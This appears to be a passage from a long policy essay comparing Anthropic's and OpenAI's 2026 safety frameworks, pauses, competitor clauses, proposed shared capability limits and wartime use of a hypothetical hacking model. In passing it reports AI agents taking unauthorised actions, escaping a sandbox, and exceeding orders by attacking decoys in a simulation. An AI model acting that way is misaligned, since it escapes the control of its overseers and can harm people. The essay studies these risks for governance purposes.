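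The policy did require some disclosure, and Anthropic may have been late with it. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos* argues that version 3.0 gave the company 30 days after certain internal deployments to publish how a new model changed its risk analysis. Counted from 24 February, that period ended on 26 March, before the system card appeared. The argument depends on whether the rule covered this internal release. If it did, Anthropic missed a modest written requirement while voluntarily taking a much more expensive step.

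Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, and Axios reports that the company called the launch deliberately more conservative. General customers therefore waited about two months after the system card was published. The wait for Astra was less than four weeks after OpenAI's first warning, although OpenAI's framework did have a line for hacking.

### The six weeks in November

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next frontier model. The six-week delay applies to training. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) described a delay to training, but *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest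 frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to a release. Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused general releases of new frontier models because its classifiers against misuse were not good enough, and that it had limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring.

Amodei wanted the time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. He wrote that no particular incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic might extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from model-building teams to safety and security work.

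This delay has one clear advantage over OpenAI's, which is that a model nobody has trained can't be stolen or attack anything. Anthropic therefore acted at the stage Mowshowitz would have preferred. But six weeks is short compared with the 20 months that the company's weapons safeguards took. In that time, 100 extra people can fix known weaknesses and perhaps improve the classifiers, though they are unlikely to take Anthropic to a new level of security.

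Outsiders also can't tell how much security or alignment work would be enough. Amodei gave a date for reviewing the decision, but the accounts of his announcement mention no test that the work has to pass. In the same essay he argued for a law against training or using models that reach certain capability thresholds unless safety improves to match. Johnson reports that he preferred this to a cap on computing power because it rewards companies for building safer technology. His own company's measures were still discretionary, but he called them first steps towards such principles, which he hoped to formalise over time.

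The delay did not obviously hurt Anthropic. Its shares, which had begun trading 11 days before, rose about 7% after the announcement. The rise fits the earlier idea that visible restraint can earn a lab valuable trust, but one morning's trading is thin evidence, and weekend rumours of a breakthrough at the company may also have lifted the price. Safety campaigners had also been pressing the company hard, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares were listed.

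In August, Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Two weeks later it disclosed that it too had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, after incidents that included unauthorised actions by Claude Mythos 5 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The two statements seem inconsistent, which is a reason not to rely on a lab's account of its own caution while events are still unfolding.

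### Did the written limit make the difference?

| Decision | Did a written limit call for it? | Who or what ended it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some Astra work, August 2026 | Yes, and arguably for a wider halt | OpenAI, as each workload met its new controls |
| OpenAI delays Astra's release, August 2026 | Yes | OpenAI's finding that its safeguards were sufficient |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview, April 2026 | No | Anthropic's release of a safer version in June |
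| Anthropic delays training its next model, November 2026 | No, Anthropic called it voluntary | Anthropic's own review, due in January 2027 |

The Anthropic cases show that a lab can hold back a dangerous model without a rule requiring it. OpenAI might therefore have delayed Astra even without the Preparedness Framework, especially so soon after the Hugging Face incident, so it is hard to attribute the whole delay to the limit.

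The limit probably affected how OpenAI behaved. Staff had a definition of Critical to test against and a name for what they found, so the company could publicly announce a worrying result overnight. Journalists could compare what OpenAI had promised with what it did. Nobody could do this with Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had made no promise about hacking. If Anthropic had sold the model to everyone in April, critics could have called the decision reckless, but they could not have said it broke a limit.

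After the announcement, nearly every decision was a matter of judgement, including which Astra work could continue and when the safeguards were good enough. Those judgements may have been sound, but the people who made them worked for a company with a finished model to sell, which is when advance limits are supposed to help. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic conceded that its assessments increasingly relied on subjective judgement, and that late in the process it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

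A written limit would be more useful if it also set the conditions for restarting. Before 28 August, OpenAI could have published the tests that its training environment had to pass, such as the share of simulated escapes that monitors must catch and the time allowed to stop one. An outside tester could then have reported whether the environment passed. Anthropic can still do this before January.

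## Should a limit give way when a rival is less careful?

A rival's carelessness is a good reason to relax a limit only if the rival's model has already made the dangerous capability available to anyone who wants it. OpenAI's 2025 framework comes fairly close to this rule. Anthropic went further in February 2026 by no longer promising to pause, although in July its policy still described a reckless rival as a future problem.

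### What holding back achieves

Suppose a rival releases a model that will help anyone break into a hospital's computers, and a careful lab has a model with the same ability. If the careful lab withholds its model, attackers will use the rival's instead, so withholding it prevents little harm. The careful lab also loses customers and staff to the rival, and perhaps its influence over how governments and other companies treat the risk. This argument implies that a lab should judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what already exists, rather than by the model's total risk.

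The argument for giving way works best for misuse, where an attacker can use one model in place of another. Even then, the rival's model has to be about as capable, as cheap and as easy to get. A model that a rival has trained but not released doesn't help attackers unless somebody steals it.

A rival's carelessness is a weak reason to relax a limit meant to prevent harm that a model causes by acting on its own. If the rival's model has a 2% chance each year of escaping control and causing a catastrophe, and the careful lab's model has an independent 2% chance, the second model raises the yearly chance of at least one catastrophe from 2% to 3.96%. The careful lab still adds almost 2 percentage points of risk, nearly as much as if the rival's model didn't exist.

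The argument about influence is harder to test. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its own first policy, and that the same ideas later informed laws in California, New York and the European Union. But Anthropic gained this influence by making a strict promise before its rivals had made any. A lab probably needs a leading model to have influence, and it could lose its lead if it paused for several years. It is much less clear that it would lose its lead if it paused for a few months.

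### OpenAI's conditions

Section 4.3 of the April 2025 framework deals with another developer that builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, but only if:

- it judges that doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
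- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

These conditions are sensible. A rumour or a forecast isn't enough to meet them, and a rival's carelessness with a hacking model doesn't justify relaxing protections in biology. But OpenAI itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase, and "more protective" could mean only slightly more. The section also makes no exception for safeguards against a model that acts on its own, where the marginal argument is weakest.

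A rival's release can also affect OpenAI's decisions without any announcement. Under section 4.2, OpenAI's safety advisory group is supposed to consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI doesn't have to tell the public how much that risk affected the judgment. A rival's release can therefore make weaker safeguards look sufficient, even though OpenAI's biology threshold uses a fixed 2021 baseline.

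### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic's first policy also had a very narrow exception for rivals. Williams and Freund describe how the exception grew, and Anthropic keeps a public list of the policy's later versions.

| Version | What it says about less careful rivals |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe |
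| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones; it would then admit the overall risk and press the US government to act |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No promise to pause; stronger safeguards depend on what rivals do, or on Anthropic having a clear lead |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Adds that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
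| 3.4, July 2026 | Keeps this arrangement and clarifies the threshold for automated AI research |

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic's default has changed. Under the old policy, the company began with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it is well ahead. The change matters most when nobody knows what rivals are doing, because the old policy would then keep the strong safeguards in place, while the new one would not require them.

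Mowshowitz observes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2024 exception applied when a rival had reached a dangerous threshold first or was about to, whereas under the new policy Anthropic is willing to get there first itself. The marginal argument can't justify that, since the first lab to release an ability adds all of the risk.

Anthropic instead relies on a collective action argument. Total risk depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded in version 3.4 that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

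Anthropic also had practical reasons. Its higher safety levels might have required protections that no company can build alone. It cites RAND's judgement that security against top-priority operations by the most capable attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from national security agencies. It also could not count on governments to coordinate the effort, since American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so loosely that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

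### What Anthropic will do alone, and when it would delay

Regardless of what rivals do, Anthropic plans to extend its existing weapons protections to more uses as models become able to help with new weapons. Once its models can automate AI research, it also plans to have its own testers find more jailbreaks than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. It publishes further goals in a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" and grades its own progress towards them, but doesn't treat them as binding.

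Its recommendations for the whole industry are more demanding, and it won't promise to follow them alone. Ideally, third parties would decide which developers must make a strong argument for safety and whether those arguments are good enough, and countries would align their standards of evidence.

If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because rivals are just as dangerous, it must explain the decision. When it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high, it must publish a risk report that compares its models and safeguards with its competitors', explains how much the comparison affected the decision, and describes what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison played a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. This is better than OpenAI's section 4.2, which lets a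 similar comparison influence a decision without any of these steps.

Appendix A sets out when Anthropic would still delay. It applies mainly to "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automating AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must know | What it then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delays development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
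| All its competitors are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument of this kind | Delays until its own protection is at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than its own and would cost it no more than it cost the competitor | Makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay |

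Neither duty to delay applies when several labs are close together and at least one is careless, which is the situation the collective-action argument describes. Anthropic also expects that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. A single secretive competitor could therefore remove both duties, because Anthropic could not show that it was well ahead or that everyone else was careful.

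The definition of "highly capable" narrows the duties further by excluding models that are dangerous only because they can hack or design weapons. Version 3.4 also clarifies that AI progress must speed up overall for the threshold to be crossed. If AI tools did much of the research but other sources of progress declined, so that the overall pace stayed the same, Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed.

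Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it sometimes does pause, as when it delayed training in November. But a company is always free to pause, so rivals can learn very little from this statement about what Anthropic will do.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic had always reserved the right to change the policy, so changing it didn't break its terms. But its staff had encouraged people to rely on the promise. Mowshowitz quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replying to a critic who had complained that the policy didn't make clear when the company would pause. Hubinger answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently hadn't read the policy. Drake Thomas, another employee, now says that the early text and many staff statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were, and that this showed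 poor judgement.

The timing makes the criticism stronger. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic warned that it was becoming hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its AI research threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model crossed it, Anthropic would have had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks of misalignment to an acceptable level. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed this threshold and kept only a higher one.

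This doesn't prove that Anthropic dropped the rule because it was about to apply. According to Thomas, staff had been able to read discussion of something like the new policy since January 2025. But Anthropic then published two more versions of the old policy, and the second, in May 2025, still contained the commitment. The company could have told outsiders much earlier that it was having doubts.

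Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made a U-turn and said it made no sense to bind itself alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". The governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objected that the point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are unfavourable. This objection seems right. Competition was the most predictable pressure on the promise, and if the promise would lapse under it, Anthropic should have said so on the first page.

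Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old rule at any cost. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong and was among the harshest, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he wanted people to hold the company accountable for having made the promise. Mowshowitz largely agreed. He thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to break the rule, but argued that Anthropic had made future agreements harder to trust and should now say it "intends" to do things rather than that it is "committed" to them.

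Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, were negative at first but became more positive. In their view, Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it openly. They prefer the last option, partly because using the exception would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They also value the new risk reports, which cover some models that the public can't use.

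But they list promises that Anthropic could reasonably have made alone, such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals, or board approval for models above a certain level of capability. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should push harder for regulation than Anthropic had. This is probably the most useful criticism, because they accept Anthropic's reasoning and ask the company to act on it.

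Another worry is that companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's will now weaken their own. Chris Painter of METR was concerned that, without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

### Two labs and one danger

This could happen even if every lab is honest. In a simple example, labs A and B have each trained a model that can help attackers, and neither has good safeguards. Each release brings 5 units of benefit. The first release causes 20 units of expected harm, but the second adds only 2, because most attackers need only one model.

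| What the labs do | Benefit | Expected harm | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither releases | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only one releases | 5 | 20 | −15 |
| Both release | 10 | 22 | −12 |

Once B has released its model, A improves the net result from −15 to −12 by releasing its own. A lab that cares about harm to everyone as much as harm to itself should therefore release its model too. Given the other's release, each lab's own release adds only 2 units of harm. Those additions sum to 4 units, but the two releases together cause 22.

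If A has to decide before it knows what B will do, its choice depends on q, the probability that B releases:

*A's expected gain from releasing = q × (5 − 2) + (1 − q) × (5 − 20) = 18q − 15*

This is positive only if q is above 83%, so A should hold back unless it is fairly sure that B will release. Suppose A would also lose influence worth 6 units if it were left behind. The gain becomes 24q − 15, and A should release once q is above 62.5%. If q is 70%, the fear of losing influence changes A's decision.

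Anthropic's 2024 exception covered a rival that was "about to pass" a threshold. If both labs had such a clause, each could relax its safeguards because it expected the other to release. They would end up at −12 even though neither had been careless first. OpenAI's clause avoids this loop because it requires OpenAI to confirm that the rival has already acted.

But even OpenAI's clause can allow risk to build up over time. Suppose labs may release any model that adds no more than 3 units of harm to what already exists. Ten releases that each add 3 units would all pass, and the total would reach 30. A limit of 10 on the total would have stopped the fourth release. OpenAI's requirement that a change must not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk has the same weakness if the company measures each change against the current level of risk.

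The duty to stay more protective than the rival helps only partly, because OpenAI's standard could still fall with the rival's. If the rival blocks 80% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could drop from 99% to 81%. If the rival then falls to 60%, OpenAI could drop to 61%. Section 4.3 also doesn't require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival improves. A better clause would measure each change against a baseline from a fixed date, cap the total risk, and end automatically once the rival had fixed its model.

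If the labs agree that neither will release, and each can check on the other, the result is 0 instead of −12. The checks can be imperfect, because even counting the loss of influence, A should hold back as long as it thinks B is less than 62.5% likely to cheat.

This assumes that the labs care about all the harm. If each lab bears only a sixth of it, as in the earlier example of a single lab, and keeps the whole benefit, then a lab that releases alone gains 5 − 3.3 = 1.7 units. It would break the agreement even if it were certain that the other lab would comply. When both release, each still gains about 1.3 units, so neither has a selfish reason to sign. Labs like these need a penalty as well as inspections, and probably a law to impose the penalty.

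Inspectors have begun to gain access to the labs, but with restrictions. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. These redactions need not ruin a mutual agreement, since a rival needs the data less than it needs a verdict from an inspector it trusts. A harder problem is that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

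Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to what the company's own risk assessment teams have. If rivals accepted evaluators on similar terms, Anthropic could get the strong evidence about competitors that Appendix A requires. Its conditional duty to match its rivals' level of protection, or delay until it could, might then apply.

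### The shared limits proposed in late 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit of this mutual kind. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the central passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*. Under the proposal, developers would commit not to cross a common limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki's example was a successor to the current method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits and milestones would follow.

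The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and gives a probability to each possible next token. Its log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A lower value means better prediction. If *p* were always 50%, the log-perplexity would be 0.69. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be.

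In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, broadened this into an appeal for labs to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

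Altman and Brockman argue that cautious labs need shared rules so that they don't fall behind, which is close to Anthropic's reason for dropping its pause. They add that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a sandbox. If so, a lab can still hold back under competition, though it loses ground by doing so. In February, one defence of Anthropic's change was that voluntary slowdowns could no longer plausibly lead to an agreement between labs. Nine months later, leading figures at both companies were discussing what such an agreement should measure.

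Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to collaborate. He calls loss an excellent research tool, but argues that a limit based on it would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage that loss measures. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an example of what such a limit would miss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

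Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between labs. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with −ln(*p*) summing to 140 for both. A model that splits the passage into 200 tokens averages 0.70 per token, while one that splits it into 280 averages 0.50 and looks far more advanced. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, provided the labs used the same text and none had trained on it.

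Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a lab could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would be bad at predicting ordinary text, so it would seem weaker than it was. They still think a simple version of the proposal, training no model with lower perplexity for at least a few months, would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing down. They also consider a numerical limit harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case.

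In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several and thanks OpenAI for publishing its figures even though doing so hurt its own interests. That is probably the right use for perplexity. A lab can measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so it is useful for setting an early limit on development. Tests of the finished model could then catch what the later training adds.

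Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs kept to it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. In the two-lab example, the checking and the penalty matter more than the choice of measure. Even a crude limit could keep both labs at 0 if each can verify that the other is complying. If nobody checks, A has to guess what B will do, however precise the limit is. Even a well-enforced agreement between companies would not cover a hostile state's own AI programme.

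## What if a state at war wants a cyberweapon?

A lab can reasonably let its own government use an existing model in a war of self-defence, provided the lab keeps control of the weights. Removing the model's safeguards or training it past the development limit is much harder to justify, because either could create a danger that outlasts the war. The published policies allow some of this, mainly because they contain so little about war.

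### One war and three requests

Suppose the later version of Heron, the invented model from the earlier example, still scores High for cybersecurity with its safeguards in place. Under OpenAI's 2023 rules, the lab may then train it but not release it. A neighbouring state invades the lab's country, guiding its missiles through a military network that Heron could probably break into and shut down. The lab's government asks it for help, which could mean any of three things.

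| Request | What the lab would do | Limit at stake | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the model | Let a few vetted officers use Heron as it is, on the lab's own machines | Deployment | An officer misuses it or finds a way round its refusals |
| Removal of safeguards | Supply a version that refuses nothing and that the lab doesn't monitor | Deployment, and security of the weights | A thief gets a version with no protections |
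| Further training | Train Heron towards Critical, so that it can plan and run a whole campaign from a stated goal | Development | A more dangerous model exists, and the enemy wants to steal it |

The government may well ask for all three at once. Heron's training makes it refuse to attack networks, so access to the protected version would not help the government stop the missiles. But an invaded country also needs to keep its power stations, hospitals and banks running, and the protected version could help find and repair flaws in their systems. A lab can therefore provide substantial help before it has to decide whether to assist an attack.

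### What the policies allow

In 2023, OpenAI counted release to trusted parties as a possible safeguard but didn't define a trusted party. The army of the lab's own country is an obvious candidate.

However, trust is a safeguard only if the trusted people don't intend to do what the limit is meant to prevent. A hospital's security team wants to use Heron to find and fix flaws, whereas the officers want to use it to break into someone's systems and shut them down. OpenAI feared that a single actor with a Critical model could break into military or industrial systems, and it made no exception for governments. Shutting down one missile network would probably fall far short of OpenAI's definition of a catastrophe, but shutting down a country's electricity might not.

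The allowance for trusted parties applied only to deployment. OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model "irrespective of deployment plans", so a lab under these rules could not avoid them by promising to give the model only to the army. The 2023 framework had a fast track for responding to urgent, newly discovered risks, but it did not loosen the limits on deployment or development.

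Anthropic came closer to addressing war in its first policy, from September 2023. In an "extreme emergency", it could "envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions". Its example was a rogue state or other clearly bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it. AI also had to be useful for the defence. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only "in consultation with governmental authorities", and would present its reasons publicly as far as possible.

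An ordinary invasion doesn't match this example, in which the danger comes from reckless AI development. But it was only an example, so a government could argue that other emergencies qualified too. Anthropic promised to consult governments but not to get their permission, and it didn't specify which governments or when the normal rules would return. It placed the clause under the procedure for updating the policy, so its board would presumably have had to approve the change. *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared the policy with government guidance and treated the clause as a narrow case of contact with government.

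The first major revision, in October 2024, removed the emergency clause, but Anthropic's changelog did not list the removal among its eleven notable changes. The new version let Anthropic give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if it could show that other controls, such as vetting, secure access, monitoring and logging, provided "equivalent levels of assurance". This would be a good test to apply when a government wants safeguards removed, but an army might refuse to let a company monitor a secret operation.

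Version 3.4, from July 2026, also has no emergency clause, and such a clause would have less to suspend now that Anthropic has dropped its promise to pause. The policy still has no threshold for hacking, so giving Heron to the army would not cross a threshold, but the officer responsible for the policy would review a major contract for consistency with it.

Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. Once models can automate AI research, it wants developers to show that no users, "including those backed by top-tier states", become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The recommendation makes no exception for a developer's own state. But these are only recommendations, and Anthropic could add a wartime exception to its own policy fairly quickly. The chief executive and the responsible officer would propose it, the board would approve it after consulting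 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company could publish it on the day it took effect. Anthropic may also leave material out of its public risk reports to comply with national security restrictions, but it must disclose the omission.

### The case for agreeing

If missiles are hitting cities and Heron could stop them, people will die because the lab refused. The lab adopted its limits to prevent mass deaths, so it would be strange to keep them when they cause such deaths. Shutting down a guidance network may also kill fewer people than bombing the buildings that contain it.

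The government also has a better claim than the lab to decide how to fight. In a democracy, voters can remove it and courts can review much of what it does. Nobody elected the lab's executives, and they haven't seen the intelligence reports. This is a good argument for letting the government choose the target, but a weaker one for letting it decide whether Heron is safe to hand over, since the lab probably knows more about that than the defence ministry. A stolen hacking model could also harm people anywhere, and a government answers only to its own citizens.

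A state may not need the lab's consent. In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of other work. It is less clear whether the president can also use the act to make a company retrain a model or remove its safeguards. But a lab that expects to lose a dispute over this might prefer to negotiate conditions first.

The enemy may have an equally capable model. In its action plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), OpenAI argued that advanced hacking ability will almost certainly spread around the world. It wanted the United States and its allies to use their temporary lead to build lasting defences before that happens. This is a strong argument for giving Heron to the people who protect the country's networks. It is a weaker argument for an attack, because breaking into the enemy's missile network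 would not remove the enemy's model or repair a power station at home.

The harm from a theft also depends on whether the enemy's model is as good as Heron. If it is, the enemy gains little by stealing Heron, although a criminal group would still gain a lot. If the enemy's model is worse, stealing Heron could give the enemy the advantage that the government wanted for itself.

### How grave must the emergency be?

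The political philosopher Michael Walzer gave the best-known account of when a state may break a fundamental rule of war. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he borrowed Winston Churchill's phrase "supreme emergency" for a danger that is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. He thought a Nazi victory was such a danger, though ordinary defeat is not. He was therefore prepared to defend Britain's bombing of German cities, which deliberately killed civilians, for the period when Britain had no other way to strike back.

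Walzer's standard is too high for the simplest request, which is to shut down a missile network. Such an attack breaks no fundamental rule of war if it is confined to military systems and any harm to civilians is proportionate. The lab hesitates because someone could steal or misuse Heron and harm bystanders. If the officers work on the lab's isolated machines under supervision, this risk may be small enough for an ordinary war of self-defence to justify it.

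Training Heron to Critical is closer to the cases Walzer had in mind, because it exposes people in countries that have no part in the war to a possible catastrophe. Anthropic's 2023 clause set a similarly high standard by requiring an imminent global catastrophe. But requiring the danger to be imminent makes further training hard to justify. In OpenAI's invented scenario, the model needed six months to reach Critical, which is too long for a country that will fall within weeks. A country that can wait six months has time to try other things.

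A long war is a possible exception. The American atomic bomb took about three years to build, and the project began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944, Allied intelligence had found that the German project was far behind, so the emergency that had justified starting the work was over. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for this reason, but almost all his colleagues kept working on the bomb, and the United States used the bombs against Japan.

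Walzer found the same pattern in the bombing of Germany. Most of the civilians died after Britain had gained powerful allies and other ways to fight, when he thought the bombing was no longer defensible. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady objected to the whole exception, partly because he saw no good reason to allow it to states but not to other groups facing destruction. A lab's emergency clause has a similar problem, since labs on both sides of a war could adopt the same wording. Even a state's public claim of self-defence does little to show that it is defending itself. Russia cited the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter when it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

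### What EternalBlue cost

The US National Security Agency (NSA) built EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows' file-sharing software. According to press reports, the agency used it for more than five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. The NSA warned the company only after learning that someone had stolen the tool, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

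On 12 May, the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread between unpatched computers, locking files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. British hospitals turned patients away, and auditors later estimated that the National Health Service had cancelled about 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. The next month another attack, NotPetya, used the same exploit and did about $10 billion of damage by the White House's estimate. Both governments attributed it to the Russian military. By their account, two of America's adversaries had used an American weapon within about ten weeks of its leak.

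Losing an unprotected copy of Heron would be worse than losing EternalBlue in one important respect, because a thief could keep using the model to find new flaws after the old ones were patched. EternalBlue used a single flaw, which Microsoft could patch, even if many customers were slow to install the patch. On the other hand, a model's weights are far larger than an exploit, which makes their theft easier to notice, and running them takes expensive chips, which keeps out small criminal groups. These obstacles probably wouldn't stop a state.

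War also makes theft more likely, because stealing Heron becomes a top priority for the enemy once it is helping to win the war. RAND doubts that anyone can yet stop the most capable states from stealing something they give such high priority. The lab's data centres could become lawful military targets too, because they would be contributing directly to the fighting.

A simple calculation shows why the length of an exception matters. Suppose an unprotected copy of Heron prevents 40 units of harm in its first month and less each month after, because the enemy repairs its systems. The chance that someone steals the copy is 2% a month, and a theft would cause 500 units of harm, so each month adds about 10 units of expected harm.

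| Month | Harm prevented | Expected harm from theft | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 10 | −5 |

The government should delete the copy after two or three months. If the chance of theft is 2% a month, a copy kept for five years has about a 70% chance of being stolen. If the chance is 10% a month, the expected harm is 50 units a month, and the lab should never have supplied the copy. Nobody could know these figures in a real war, but a lab can usually tell whether a proposal depends on keeping a dangerous copy for years.

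Emergencies are easy to prolong because the people who hold the extra powers usually decide whether to give them up. Under a 1976 US law, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the emergency declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. An end date therefore does little to limit an exception if the person who wanted it can extend it alone.

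The attack itself could also widen the war. Military networks often serve several purposes, so an enemy that finds an intruder in its missile control system may not know whether the target is its conventional or its nuclear forces. It might then use weapons it fears losing. Heron could make this more likely if it went beyond its orders, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it attacked decoys in OpenAI's simulation. It would be hard to get dependable evidence that a model trained to turn a general's broad aim into a campaign would stay within its orders.

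### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

No lab has publicly faced this case in full. The nearest real conflict, between Anthropic and the US Defense Department in 2026, was about usage rules. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for every lawful purpose, but the company wanted assurances that the military would not use them for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance.

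Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the sequence of events in the court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but kept these two prohibitions. In January 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk, and three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

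Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts, because the department had relied on two separate legal powers, and the courts ruled differently. In August, a federal judge in California found that the department had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on the use of AI. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Huamani reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). The second ruling lets the Pentagon continue to remove Claude and bar its use in Defense Department work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

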